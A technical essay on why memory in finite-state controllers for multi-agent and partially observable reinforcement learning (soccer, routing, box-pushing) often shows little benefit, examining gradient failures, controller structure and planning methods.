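A weight of agent $k$ appears only in agent $k$'s term. When the central learner differentiates with respect to that weight, the derivatives of all the other terms are zero, which leaves the quantity that agent $k$ would compute alone. The two methods also draw their games from the same distribution, because the policies are the same under both. The theorem requires all the agents to learn at the same time. One version of the paper leaves the nodes out of the proof for simplicity, but the conference version includes them, so the theorem covers agents with memory.

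*A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing* (Tao, Baxter and Weaver, 2025; written in 2001) describes the same advantage for routers that learn where to send data packets. The only information a router needs from elsewhere in the network is the reward.

If the soccer players failed to find a good use for their nodes, the theorem rules out separate learning as the cause, because a central learner working on the same controllers would have made the same changes.

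### Where the learning can stop

Gradient methods of this kind lead to a local optimum, which may be far from the best policy. It may not even be a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can raise the team's value by changing its own policy alone. With its teammates' policies fixed, an agent may have a policy that no small change would improve but a large change would. An agent could therefore be stuck with a controller that makes poor use of its nodes even if a better one exists.

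Peshkin and colleagues also argued that every strict Nash equilibrium, where any change by one agent alone lowers the value, is a local optimum. Their proof considers changes by only one agent at a time, so it doesn't rule out small joint changes that raise the value. For example, if the value is $3w_1w_2-w_1^2-w_2^2$, either agent lowers it by moving alone from $w_1=w_2=0$, but the two raise it by 0.01 if both move to 0.1.

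The first test was a small game in which both agents see the whole state, so memory cannot help. Agent 1 chooses between a safe branch worth 5 and a risky one. On the risky branch, the team earns 10 if both agents then choose the same action and loses 10 if their actions differ. If agent 2 would choose more or less at random, agent 1 does best to take the safe branch, and agent 2 then has no reason to settle on an action.

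The learners typically drifted towards this poor equilibrium at first. But they represented probabilities in a way that kept them above zero, so agent 1 still occasionally took the risky branch. That gave agent 2 a reason to commit to one action. The risky branch then became the better choice, and all ten runs ended close to the maximum of 10.

### The soccer game

The soccer game takes place on a 6 by 5 grid, with two learning players against one opponent that follows a fixed strategy. The learners start at random places in the right half and the opponent in the left half. Any of the three may start with the ball. On each step a player moves north, south, east or west, stays still, or passes. A pass gives the ball to the teammate on the next step.

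The simulator carries out the chosen actions in random order. If a player tries to enter an occupied cell, it stays where it is and the player in that cell gets the ball. A game ends when the ball enters either goal, and the reward is 1 or −1.

A learner can see who has the ball and whether each of the four neighbouring cells is open, occupied or outside the field. It cannot see its own position, the goals or any player further away. It also cannot tell whether a neighbouring player is its teammate or the opponent, except when possession of the ball reveals it.

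Three players can occupy different cells in $30\times29\times28$ ways, and any of them can hold the ball, which gives 73,080 states. A learner can distinguish at most 165 situations, because only two other players can be next to it and it can have walls on at most two sides. When no other player is close, the twelve cells away from the edge all look the same.

A player with memory could therefore record plenty of information. For example, if it remembered leaving the top wall two steps ago, it would know which row it was in.

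Peshkin and colleagues trained teams against three kinds of opponent:

- a random opponent, which chooses every action with equal probability;
- a greedy opponent, which moves towards the player with the ball and stays there, or runs for the goal if it has the ball itself;
- a defensive opponent, which runs to its own goal and never leaves the area in front of it.

Each training run used only one kind of opponent, so a player never had to remember earlier moves to work out which kind it was facing.

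### What reactive players achieved

Peshkin and colleagues compared reactive players with a central Q-learner that chose the actions of both players. Q-learning estimates the future reward of each action in each situation and picks the action with the highest estimate. The results are averages over ten runs, with a discount factor of 0.999.

The Q-learner seemed to find the best joint policy when it could see the whole field, though it learned slowly against the random opponent. When it received only the two players' local views, it reached a good policy in some runs and a bad one in others. The separate reactive players did considerably better than the Q-learner with local views, even though each player had only its own view and the Q-learner had both.

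Peshkin and colleagues attributed the improvement to combining policy search with a different class of policies. Their players could choose actions at random, while the Q-learner's final policy was deterministic. The comparison changed both the learning method and the class of policies, so it does not show how much each contributed.

Memory may also have added less because Peshkin and colleagues' reactive players could already choose actions randomly, and random choice, like memory, can get an agent out of a useless loop.

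The reactive players also learned to cooperate. When Peshkin and colleagues removed the pass action, the team did significantly worse against the greedy and defensive opponents. It did equally well against the random opponent, probably because running straight for the goal was enough. They suggested that a player passes whenever it meets the opponent, since it does not know where it is relative to the goal. A player can follow such a rule without memory because it sees both the ball and the occupied cell when it decides.

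### The result with four nodes

Peshkin and colleagues then repeated the experiment with four-node controllers and found that performance "did not improve appreciably". They expected internal state to be important in future experiments on a larger field with more players.

They gave no scores for these runs and did not specify how many there were, how long training lasted or which opponents the four-node teams faced. Their description could be consistent with a modest benefit, or with a large benefit in a few runs that the others cancelled out.

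The best possible score for players with local views is also unknown, because computing it was impractical. The score of the Q-learner that saw the whole field is an upper limit, since a team with less information cannot beat the best policy for a team with more. But memory could not close the whole gap between that learner and the reactive players, because part of the gap comes from things that neither player ever observed.

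Memory that only helped the team score sooner would also barely change its return, because with a discount factor of 0.999, a goal scored ten steps earlier is worth only about 1% more. To make a clear difference, memory would have to turn defeats or endless games into wins.

The published experiments do not test the expectation about larger games. In one, two learners with four nodes each faced a greedy and a defensive opponent together. A Q-learner with a full view would have needed a table of about 95 million entries, one for each combination of state and joint action on the same field, so Peshkin and colleagues compared their players only with a central Q-learner that had local views. The four-node players were considerably more successful, but reactive players had also beaten such a learner in the smaller game. The trial included no reactive team, so it does not show whether memory helped.

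Peshkin and colleagues also ran informal trials with one defensive opponent and a growing number of greedy ones. With more than two greedy opponents, the learners usually ran to their own goal and stayed there. This may have been the best two players could do against so many, or it may have been a local optimum, where attacking briefly only led to more goals against them. The learners' team stayed at two players throughout, and the trials did not compare different amounts of memory.

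They gave no reasons for their expectation, but features of the game make it plausible. On a field twice as long and twice as wide, the share of cells away from the edge rises from 40% to 67%, so a player without memory is lost more of the time. With several opponents, a player could also benefit from remembering which one chases the ball and which stays in front of the goal, because the two look the same from an adjacent cell.

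### What four Moore nodes can represent

The type of controller suggests another reason for the null result. In Peshkin and colleagues' definition, a player's action depends only on its current node. They did not make the following calculation, which is inferred from that definition.

Suppose a four-node controller makes no use of the past. Its next node then depends only on the current observation, and the probability of action $a$ after observation $o$ is

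$$P(a\mid o)=\sum_{q=1}^{4}P(q\mid o)\,P(a\mid q).$$

With a four-node controller, the player's action probabilities for every observation are a mixture of the same four distributions. A reactive policy can use any distribution over the six actions for each observation, so the controller cannot copy every reactive policy.

How much this matters depends on how many different actions good play requires. If six equally common observations each call for a different action, a reactive player can be right every time, but a four-node player can be right at most four times in six. Its chance of taking the right action after an observation is at most the highest probability that any of its nodes gives that action. Each node's probabilities sum to 1, so the six maxima add up to at most 4. Using the past does not raise this limit, because the action still depends only on the node.

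A controller with six nodes, one for each action, can copy any reactive policy in this game, because it can reproduce a random choice between actions by choosing its next node at random. *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (Meuleau, Kim and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1999) instead uses one node per observation, which would require up to 165 nodes in soccer.

If good play needs only four actions, such as three directions and a pass, four nodes can copy the reactive policy exactly. But each node then stands for one action, so the player can remember only its last action.

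A small controller is sometimes enough. *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues, 2013) describes an agent that carries loads along a corridor. This 1999 paper introduced the learning method for these controllers. The agent recognises the two ends of the corridor but cannot tell the places between them apart or see whether it is loaded. With one node for each direction, it can keep going until it reaches an end and then turn round. Two nodes are optimal for this problem.

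A soccer player may need to remember more than its last move. To also record whether the player saw the top wall earlier, the controller needs two "move north" nodes. Combining four memory values freely with six actions takes up to $4\times6=24$ nodes, while a Mealy controller could do the same with four.

The restriction to Moore controllers seems to have hurt performance less in soccer than in the box-pushing problem, since Peshkin and colleagues reported no drop. Four actions may have been enough to play well, in which case the players gained little from being able to remember their last action. Or the restriction may have reduced the team's reward and memory may have made up for the loss. Runs with six-node or Mealy controllers could have helped to distinguish these explanations.

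### Could the learning method have found a use for memory?

Memory had already helped in a single-agent problem that used the same learning method. Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pole on a moving cart without observing the speed of either. A reactive policy failed because position and angle alone do not show which way the pole is falling. Controllers with two, three, four and ten nodes did progressively better.

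The agent in that problem had only two actions, so any reactive policy needed at most two nodes, and a four-node controller had room left for memory. Soccer has six actions, so four nodes may leave no room for memory.

Extra nodes can also slow learning. In the pole experiments, a two-node controller learned more slowly than a reactive policy when the agent could see speeds as well as positions, which Meuleau and colleagues attributed to the larger number of policies it had to search. In soccer, a reactive player has 825 independent probabilities to learn if it meets all 165 situations, while a four-node player has about 2,000. The gradient may also contain little information about how to use memory at the start, because switching nodes has no effect while they all produce the same behaviour.

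Even with ten nodes, performance in the pole problem improved in steps, and Meuleau and colleagues stopped after 500,000 iterations without knowing whether it would rise further. A soccer run that ended on a plateau could make memory look useless.

### The same method in a network of routers

Later work applied the method to much larger teams. Peshkin's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning by Policy Search* (2003), covers finite-state controllers and teams of separate learners. Its most complex test is a simulated network whose routers learn where to send packets. Peshkin and Savova tested the method on several networks in *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Routing*, including a grid of 36 routers and a telephone network of 116. Each router saw the destination of the packet it was handling but not the queues elsewhere.

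Reactive routers performed well, particularly where traffic was heavy and the best policy split it at random between two routes. Peshkin and Savova also tried giving each router a controller with a few bits of memory, but this did not improve performance and slowed learning somewhat. They did not report figures for these runs or say which networks they used.

This is weak evidence against the expectation that larger teams need memory. The teams were many times larger than the soccer team, but the task was different, and nobody varied the number of routers to see whether the benefit of memory changed.

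Memory can help with routing, as one of Tao and colleagues' examples shows. A router receives two packets on every step and has two links to choose from. The fast link takes one time unit but can carry only one packet at a time, and the penalty for a dropped packet is 21 points. The slow link takes six time units but can carry both packets.

| Policy | Average reward per step |
|---|---|
| Always use the fast link | −22 |
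| Always use the slow link | −12 |
| Use the fast link with probability 1/4 | −10.75 |
| Alternate between the links | −7 |

Tao and colleagues calculated the first three values, and their router learned the policy in the third row, which is the best one without memory. The last row follows from the same costs. A router that remembers where it sent the previous packet can alternate, so each link carries one packet per step at a cost of $1+6=7$. One bit of memory would therefore cut the cost by about a third.

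Peshkin and Savova's routers queued waiting packets, so an unlucky run of random choices would often delay packets instead of losing them, and alternating would probably gain less. Their usual starting policy may also have worked against memory. Random starts often led to poor local optima, so Peshkin and Savova began with routers that sent 99% of packets along the shortest path. If the memory runs began the same way, the routers already had a settled policy that did not use their nodes, like the agents in the cue problem that always say "left".

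## Experiments on whether learning finds a use for memory

The learning rule for the soccer players trains node changes and actions together. Memory increases reward only when the nodes record useful information and the player's actions depend on the current node. Learning either one alone brings no extra reward, so a learner can fail to use its memory in a task that needs it.

### When the gradient for the memory is zero

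Aberdeen and Baxter (2002), in *Scaling Internal-State Policy-Gradient Methods for POMDPs*, reported that controllers with small random starting parameters failed to learn to use their nodes in non-trivial problems. Their Theorem 4 helps to explain why. In their controllers, an agent that is in node $q$ and observes $o$ moves to node $q'$ with probability $P(q'\mid q,o)$, then takes action $a$ with probability $P(a\mid q',o)$. These are Mealy controllers. The theorem has two conditions:

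- After any given observation, the probabilities of the next node are the same whichever node the agent is in.
- After any given observation, all nodes choose actions with the same probabilities.

If both conditions hold, the gradient of the long-run average reward with respect to the memory's parameters is exactly zero. The condition on actions is enough by itself, because if all nodes act alike, moving between them has no effect on the world, and changing the node probabilities cannot change the reward.

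A single-agent version of the cue problem shows when learning gets past this point. The agent moves to node 1 with probability $p_L$ after a left cue and $p_R$ after a right cue, and otherwise to node 2. It then answers "left" with probability $a_1$ in node 1 and $a_2$ in node 2. Its chance of being right is

$$V=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(p_L-p_R)(a_1-a_2).$$

The difference $p_L-p_R$ measures how much the node reveals about the cue, and $a_1-a_2$ measures how differently the agent acts in the two nodes. The gradient for $p_L$ is half of $a_1-a_2$, and the gradient for $a_1$ is half of $p_L-p_R$. The signal for improving the memory therefore depends on the actions, and vice versa.

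| Starting point | $p_L,\ p_R$ | $a_1,\ a_2$ | Gradient for $p_L$ | Gradient for $a_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes record nothing and act alike | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Nodes record something but act alike | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Nodes record nothing but act differently | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Small differences in both | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

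If the nodes record nothing and act alike, an exact gradient learner never moves. If they act alike but already record something, it can escape in one step. With a learning rate of 0.05, $a_1$ rises from 0.5 to 0.505 and $a_2$ falls to 0.495, and the gradient for the memory is positive from then on. Aberdeen and Baxter likewise noted that a single step may break the conditions of their theorem, and that slightly stricter conditions lead to permanent failure.

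If all of a controller's probabilities start uniform, its nodes are identical, and they stay identical under an exact gradient because every step changes them in the same way. Boularias and Chaib-draa (2009), in *Predictive Representations for Policy Gradient in POMDPs*, avoided this by starting with random probabilities for node changes and uniform probabilities only for actions, as in the second row of the table. Their controllers reached locally optimal values on four standard single-agent problems.

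Small random differences are enough, in principle, for learning to find a use for memory. Starting from the last row of the table, an exact gradient learner enlarges both differences by 5% per step and uses its memory fully after about 80 steps. If the learner has to estimate the gradient from trials, one trial gives an estimate for $p_L$ with a standard deviation of about 1, while the true value is 0.01. It needs about 10,000 trials to reduce the error to the size of the true value.

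But noise can also start the learning. Meuleau and colleagues began all their experiments from uniform distributions and estimated the gradient from trials. Their controllers still learned to use several nodes to balance a pole, probably because random errors in the gradient estimates made the nodes differ.

### Controllers with few exits per node

Aberdeen and Baxter's remedy was to use many nodes but let each one lead to only a few others. In such a sparse controller, different histories tend to lead to different nodes even before learning, so the nodes already hold some information about the history. With 20 nodes and three exits drawn at random for each combination of node and observation, two different observations in the same node have no exit in common about 60% of the time. In a dense controller with uniform probabilities, every observation is equally likely to lead to any of the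 20 nodes.

Aberdeen and Baxter tested this on a problem called Heaven/Hell. An agent starts in one of two worlds that differ in whether heaven lies to the left or the right of a junction. It sees everything except which world it is in. To find out, it must first visit a signpost, then remember the direction until it gets to the junction. Rewards can come up to 11 steps after the actions that earned them. A controller with three nodes is enough in theory, but they used 20. They ran two learning methods ten times each. One computes the gradient from a model of the problem, and the other estimates it from experience.

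| Controller | Gradient from | Average reward (×100) | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three exits per node | model | 9.01 | 10 of 10 |
| Three exits per node | experience | 6.49 | 8 of 10 |
| Dense | model | 0.005 | 0 of 10 |
| Dense | experience | 0.018 | 0 of 10 |

The best possible value is 9.09, or one reward every 11 steps. A run counted as successful if it reached 5. A designer who tried only dense controllers would have found no benefit from memory, even though the task cannot be done well without it.

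Aberdeen and Baxter started the dense controllers with every table parameter at zero, a particularly bad choice because it makes all probabilities uniform and the nodes symmetric. The gradient computed from a model was so small that it was zero to within the computer's precision. The experiment therefore shows that sparse connections solve the problem, but not how often a dense controller would fail from a random start. The dense runs that learned from experience are more informative, because they had some noise to separate the nodes and still failed. They may have failed because the reward came so late and because each gradient estimate averaged over ten million steps, which left little noise.

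The delay matters because of how the method assigns credit. It keeps a running total of recent node changes and multiplies it by a factor $\beta$ on every step, so a node change made $k$ steps before a reward gets credit in proportion to $\beta^k$. A choice made 11 steps earlier keeps 90% of its credit with $\beta=0.99$, the value used in Heaven/Hell, but would keep 31% with $\beta=0.9$. However, a higher $\beta$ increases the variance of the estimate, which after $T$ steps is proportional to $1/[T(1-\beta)]$. Learning to remember something for longer therefore takes more experience, even if the memory itself needs no more nodes.

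### A maze that needs memory and a factory that does not

In the Pentagon problem, a robot moves through corridors to a goal and then starts again. Its actions fail 12% of the time and its sensors are wrong just as often, so it soon loses track of its position. A one-node controller here is a reactive policy, so the results give a fair measure of what memory adds. The table shows average rewards over ten runs, multiplied by 100. The last column is for a version that also learns from experience but tracks the probability of being in each node instead of picking one node at random, which removes one source of noise.

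| Nodes | Exits per node | Model | Experience | Experience, tracking node probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1.35 | – |
| 5 | 2 | 2.55 | 2.06 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.50 | 2.18 | 2.19 |
| 20 | 2 | 2.50 | 2.12 | 2.11 |
| 20 | 3 | 2.89 | 2.15 | 2.26 |

For the plain method that learns from experience, going from one node to five raises the average reward by about half, so the robot reaches the goal about once every 49 steps instead of once every 74. Further nodes add little. With a model, going from 5 to 20 nodes brings no improvement when each node has two exits, but a third exit raises the value from 2.50 to 2.89. More than three exits caused failures, which Aberdeen and Baxter attributed to small initial gradients. A designer using this method therefore needs enough exits per node to represent a good policy, but few enough for learning to start.

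An agent trained with the full belief state over the 209 world states reached 3.65 in its best run, higher than any controller, but averaged only 2.67. The 20-node controllers with three exits averaged 2.89, although they had far less information. Poor learning can evidently hide the value of a perfect summary of the past, just as it can hide the value of a small controller.

The third test was a factory with two robots. One carries unfinished parts from the left to a machine in the middle, and the other carries finished parts from the machine to the right. Each robot can be in 13 places, facing four ways, loaded or empty, and a part may or may not be waiting at the machine. That makes $104^2\times 2=21{,}632$ states. A robot sees only which directions are blocked by walls and whether it is in the top corridor. Its actions and sensors each fail 10% of the time.

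All ten runs without internal state matched a policy designed by hand, delivering about one part every 15 steps. The robots learned to circle the factory in opposite directions, which reduced collisions. They also learned to wait when a sensor failed and take another reading on the next step, which substituted for remembering the previous reading.

The factory shows that a team problem can have many hidden states and still need no memory for good performance. It is weaker evidence about decentralised teams. Aberdeen and Baxter describe 1,024 joint observations and 16 joint actions, and their policies were tables with an entry for each observation. If the robots shared one such table, each could react to what the other saw. Aberdeen and Baxter also did not train a version with memory, so memory might have beaten the hand-designed policy.

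### What spare nodes do to the search

Extra nodes slowed learning in the load-carrying task as well as in pole balancing. Peshkin and Shelton (2002), in *Learning from Scarce Experience*, used a version in which the agent always knows its position but not whether it is loaded. Two nodes are again enough for the best return, 13 loads in 100 steps. In averages over 80 runs, the reactive policy learned fastest but levelled off at a much lower return. Controllers with more nodes could all reach 13 loads in principle, but larger ones learned more slowly.

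These learners reused old data, weighting each past trial by how much more or less likely a new policy was to produce it than the policies that had generated the data. A standard gradient learner with two nodes, which discarded each trial after one use, improved very slowly. The soccer players learned by a similar standard method, so they may have needed a lot of experience before memory helped. After a short training run, a reactive policy can outperform one with a single bit of memory, even in a task where the policy with memory eventually does much better.

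By contrast, spare nodes helped the search algorithms of Lusena and colleagues, which had an exact model of the problem and searched for a good policy by changing entries in a lookup table. In McCallum's maze, a standard test problem, two nodes are enough for the best policy. The table shows how many of 100 runs found that policy.

| Search method | 2 nodes | 3 nodes | 4 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
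| Local search: accept only improvements | 34% | 57% | 63% |
| Simulated annealing: also accept some random changes early on | 72% | 87% | 90% |
| Genetic algorithm: recombine a population of policies | 36% | 30% | 32% |

Lusena and colleagues suggested that extra nodes help because they add dimensions to the space of policies, so a search that would stop at a local optimum in the smaller space may find a way around it in the larger one. They reported this benefit for all their problems and all three methods, but their figures include exceptions. The genetic algorithm did not benefit in McCallum's maze. In another maze, maze10, local search succeeded in only 1% to 7% of runs with two to seven nodes, with no clear trend as nodes were added.

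Even where the effect is strong, restarting a smaller search may work just as well. At least one of three independent two-node local searches would find the best policy in McCallum's maze about 71% of the time, compared with 63% for a single four-node search. The better choice depends on how much longer the four-node search takes.

Extra nodes can also create a local optimum that the reactive policy does not have. In an example from Boularias and Chaib-draa, an agent at a junction earns 1/2 for going left and 1 for going right. A reactive learner simply shifts towards the right. They then gave the agent a controller with two adjustable numbers. With probability $\theta_1$ it enters a node where it goes left with probability $\theta_2$. Otherwise it enters a node where it goes right with probability $1-\theta_2$. Any other move earns nothing, so the value is

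$$V=\tfrac12\,\theta_1\theta_2+(1-\theta_1)(1-\theta_2).$$

The best policy has $\theta_1=\theta_2=0$ and earns 1. But at $\theta_1=\theta_2=1$ the agent always goes left and earns 1/2, and no small change improves this. If the starting values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the learner follows the exact gradient, it ends at the worse policy with probability 2/9.

Whether spare nodes help a search therefore depends on the problem and the method. Lusena and colleagues' algorithms could compute each policy's exact value, so a larger search space only increased computing time. A learner that estimates values from trials also needs more trials in a larger space, as Peshkin and Shelton's results show.

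### Memory with a structure built in

A designer can make learning easier by fixing part of how the memory works. Geiger, Eloy and Wyart (2021), in *How Memory Architecture Affects Learning in a Simple POMDP*, studied this with two slot machines. One pays out more often, but the agent does not know which. The agent sees its last choice and the result, and has $M$ memory nodes.

A good way to use the nodes is as a measure of confidence. The agent keeps playing the same machine, moving up a level after a win and down after a loss, and switches machines when it loses at the lowest level. At the highest level it rarely steps down. If the machines win with probabilities $(1+\mu)/2$ and $(1-\mu)/2$, then over a very long run the agent plays the worse one for a fraction

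$$q=\frac{\alpha^{2M-1}}{\alpha^{2M-1}+1},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1-\mu}{1+\mu}$$

of the time. For machines that win 60% and 40% of the time, this gives:

| Nodes | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of plays on the worse machine | 40% | 23% | 5.5% | 0.2% |

Memory is extremely valuable in this task, but learning usually did not find this use for it. When Geiger and colleagues allowed moves between any two nodes and started from random policies, the results were very poor. Allowing moves only between neighbouring nodes in a chain gave much better results, though still not the best possible. When they started close to the confidence policy, learning stayed near it. The nodes could therefore represent a good policy, but the random starts led to worse local optima. Noise did not cause this, because they computed the gradient from a full model of the problem.

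They also tried a fixed record of the agent's last $m$ choices and results, where the agent controls what it stores only through the machines it plays. Agents learned faster and reached better policies than with free nodes. An agent can still preserve old information by repeating the oldest choice it remembers. This keeps the same pattern of choices circulating through the record, and the agent can change the pattern when it learns something new. Boularias and Chaib-draa similarly based their agents' memory on sequences of real observations and actions instead of free nodes, and obtained slightly higher final values.

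Current work uses both approaches. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) treats actions and node changes as parts of one stochastic policy that a gradient method can train. In *Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026), which deals with several agents, the designer chooses in advance how each agent's internal state changes, for example by using a window over recent observations and actions. The agents then learn only how to act, so a zero gradient for the memory does not matter. But learning cannot repair a badly chosen rule. In the shuttle problem, for example, Kutay and colleagues' sliding window earned no reward.

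### Giving credit for what an agent stores

Much of the recent research on learning to remember concerns language models that write notes to themselves. The notes serve the same purpose as a controller's nodes, though there are vastly more possible notes than nodes in any of these controllers. It is again hard to tell which changes to the memory led to a reward. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes assigning credit for storing, retrieving and updating information as beyond the typical look-ahead of current methods.

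Tang, Liu and Sarabi (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, developed a method that compares the memory before and after each change. One model, the writer, goes through a long document in pieces and rewrites a short note after each piece. A second model, the reader, uses the note to extract information from the document, and it does not change during training. Let $F_{t,j}$ be the reader's score on piece $j$ when it has the note from step $t$. In a document of $N$ pieces, the credit for rewrite $t$ is

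$$MG_t=\sum_{j=t}^{N}\big(F_{t,j}-F_{t-1,j}\big).$$

Suppose three pieces remain and the old note would give a score of 0.6 on each. With the new note, the scores are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The credit for the rewrite is the total improvement, $0+0.1+0.2=0.3$. Counting only the improvement on the current piece would give a credit of 0, and adding up the new scores would give 2.1, of which 1.8 would have been scored with the old note.

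The training signal for a rewrite is its own credit plus the credit of all later rewrites. This equals the usual sum of future scores minus the total score the old note would have received on the remaining pieces. The subtracted amount is fixed before the writer chooses, so subtracting it does not change the expected gradient but can reduce the noise in the estimate. In a test with an untrained writer, Tang and colleagues measured a 25% reduction in the variance of the gradient estimate.

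They scored the reader on scientific papers with F1, a measure out of 100 that combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the reader extracts.

| | F1 for entities | F1 for relations | Average note length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 40.0 | 18.0 | – |
| Untrained writer | 37.8 | 15.5 | 202 |
| Writer trained with this credit | 51.3 | 26.5 | 43 |

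The notes made the reader slightly worse before training, but after training they raised its score by 11.3 points for entities and 8.5 for relations, and were about 79% shorter. Tang and colleagues also trained writers in three other ways, using only the document's final score, all future scores without the subtraction, or only a rewrite's effect on the current piece. None of these consistently beat having no memory on both tasks. Someone who tried only those methods could easily have concluded that the task did not need memory.

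However, a method that leaves the expected gradient unchanged cannot help when that gradient is exactly zero. If the reader ignored its notes, every $F_{t,j}$ would equal $F_{t-1,j}$ and no rewrite would earn credit, as in the theorem of Aberdeen and Baxter. Tang and colleagues avoid this because their reader is a trained language model that already responds to what it reads, unlike a small controller trained from scratch.

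Keeping the reader fixed also makes the results easier to interpret. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) points out that if the writer and the reader learn together, a better answer may come from better reading instead of better memory. Comparisons of recurrent and feed-forward teams have the same ambiguity if the networks also differ in size or ease of training.

Other methods assign credit to individual stored items. *MemCredit* (2026) estimates an item's value by comparing an agent's decisions with and without it in the same situation. *Memory-R2* (2026) deals with agents whose memories diverge over many sessions, so that later rewards are no longer directly comparable. *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026) notes that when an agent retrieves several memories together, the shared result does not show how much each one contributed.

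In a team, the same complication arises between different agents' memories. In the cue problem where both agents must be right, giving one agent memory raises the score by half a point if its partner remembers the cue and by nothing if it doesn't. All these methods were designed for single agents, and applying them to a team would require comparisons that change several agents' memories together.

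### Could this explain the soccer result?

The soccer experiment probably did not start at the point where the gradient is exactly zero. Peshkin and colleagues drew the reactive players' starting parameters at random and described no separate procedure for the four-node players. If the four-node players' starting parameters were also random, their nodes differed from the start.

The players had Moore controllers, which choose a move based only on the current node. If all the nodes had kept acting alike, the players' move probabilities would have been the same whatever they saw. They apparently performed about as well as the reactive players, so they must have learned to use their nodes to react to what they saw.

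Learning could still have stopped once each observation led to a suitable node, because memory helps only if the next node also depends on the current one. The gradient towards that dependence may have been small compared with the noise, particularly since a goal could come many steps after the information that made it possible. The failures of Aberdeen and Baxter's dense controllers make this plausible, but Meuleau and colleagues' success with pole balancing shows that learning does not always stop at that point.

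Geiger and colleagues started some of their runs from a policy already known to use memory well. A soccer team could likewise start from a hand-built controller that remembers, for example, which row a player is in, with enough nodes to hold that information as well as choose a move. If the team still used its memory after learning and scored more goals than reactive players, the original null result would be due to a failure of the search or too few nodes, rather than to memory being useless in the game.

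## Computing the best controllers of each size on small problems

If the designer has an exact model of the task, a planner can compute controllers without trial and error. Solving the value equations gives each team's exact value, so sampling noise does not affect the comparison between controller sizes. However, the planner may not find the best controllers of each size, so a plot of value against the number of nodes does not directly measure what memory is worth. On some tasks, the planner's failures hide most of the benefit.

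### Improving one node at a time

Bounded policy iteration keeps the number of nodes fixed and improves them one by one. Bernstein and colleagues describe the version for teams. For two agents $i$ and $j$, it works as follows:

1. Solve the value equations to get $V(q_i,q_j,s)$ for every pair of nodes and every world state.
2. Pick one node $q_i$ of one agent.
3. Look for new action and next-node probabilities for that node, assuming that the agents follow their old controllers from the next step on.
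4. If the new probabilities are better, install them and recompute the values.
5. Stop when no node of either agent can improve.

The third step is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly and exactly. It maximises a margin $\varepsilon$ subject to

$$V(q_i,q_j,s)+\varepsilon\le\sum_{a}P(a_j\mid q_j)\Big[x(a_i)R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s',o,q'}x(a_i,o_i,q_i')\,P(q_j'\mid q_j,a_j,o_j)\,P(s',o\mid s,a)\,V(q',s')\Big]$$

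for every state $s$ and every partner node $q_j$. The unknowns are $x(a_i)$, the probability of action $a_i$, and $x(a_i,o_i,q_i')$, the probability of taking action $a_i$ and then moving to node $q_i'$ if the observation is $o_i$. The partner's probabilities and the old values are constants, so no unknown multiplies another.

An update never lowers the team's value, but the process often stops while improvements are still possible. The new probabilities must do at least as well as the old ones in every state and for every partner node, including combinations that the team never reaches. The program also optimises only one step ahead and changes one agent at a time, so it misses improvements that need several nodes, or both agents, to change together.

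### Solving for all the probabilities at once

Amato, Bernstein and Zilberstein (2009), in *Optimizing fixed-size stochastic controllers for POMDPs and decentralized POMDPs*, treated the values as unknowns too. Their nonlinear program has three sets of unknowns: each agent's action probabilities, each agent's next-node probabilities, and the value $z(q,s)$ of every combination of nodes and world state. It maximises

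$$\sum_s b_0(s)\,z(q^0,s),$$

the team's value from its starting nodes and starting distribution. The value equations become constraints, so the values always match the probabilities. Further constraints make each set of probabilities non-negative and make it sum to 1.

The best solution of this program gives the best controllers of the chosen size. The controllers need to perform well only from the actual start, and all nodes of all agents can change together. However, the problem is harder to solve. For two agents, a single term in a constraint can multiply two action probabilities, two next-node probabilities and a value, and a problem of this kind can have many local optima.

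Amato and colleagues used a general-purpose solver called snopt. It repeatedly approximates the problem near the current point with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, solves this simpler problem, and moves to a new point. This leads to a nearby local optimum. They noted that some methods guarantee finding the global optimum, but doubted that these could handle even small team problems. For each controller size, they ran the solver from ten random deterministic controllers and reported the average, so their figures understate the best controllers it found.

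To reach larger sizes, they also tried fixing the action at every node except the first, so that the solver chooses only the moves between those nodes. This loses little if every useful action is assigned to enough nodes.

### Value by number of nodes

In the box-pushing task, two agents start in the bottom corners of a grid with four columns and three rows. Each sees only what is directly in front of it. Pushing a small box to the top row earns 10 points. Pushing the large box there earns 100, but it moves only if both agents push together. The team loses 5 points when an agent bumps into something and 0.1 points for every step. The table shows Amato and colleagues' average values for Moore controllers. A dash means that the method could not solve or represent that size, or that no result is listed.

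| Nodes per agent | Nonlinear program | Nonlinear program, fixed actions | Bounded policy iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.6 | – | −10.4 |
| 2 | 32.0 | −6.3 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 46.3 | 5.1 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 50.6 | 18.8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | – | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| 6 | – | 73.2 | – |
| 7 | – | 80.5 | – |

With three nodes, the nonlinear program found controllers with almost five times the value of those from bounded policy iteration. A designer using bounded policy iteration would therefore have seen much less benefit from memory on the same task. Fixing the actions worked badly with up to four nodes because the method then assigned them at random. Five nodes are the fewest that allow a free opening node and one node for each of the four actions. With fixed actions, the seven-node run took about four minutes, compared with 86 minutes for four nodes with free actions.

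Even the value of 80.5 is well below the 123 of a one-node Mealy controller, so this rise again overstates the benefit of memory.

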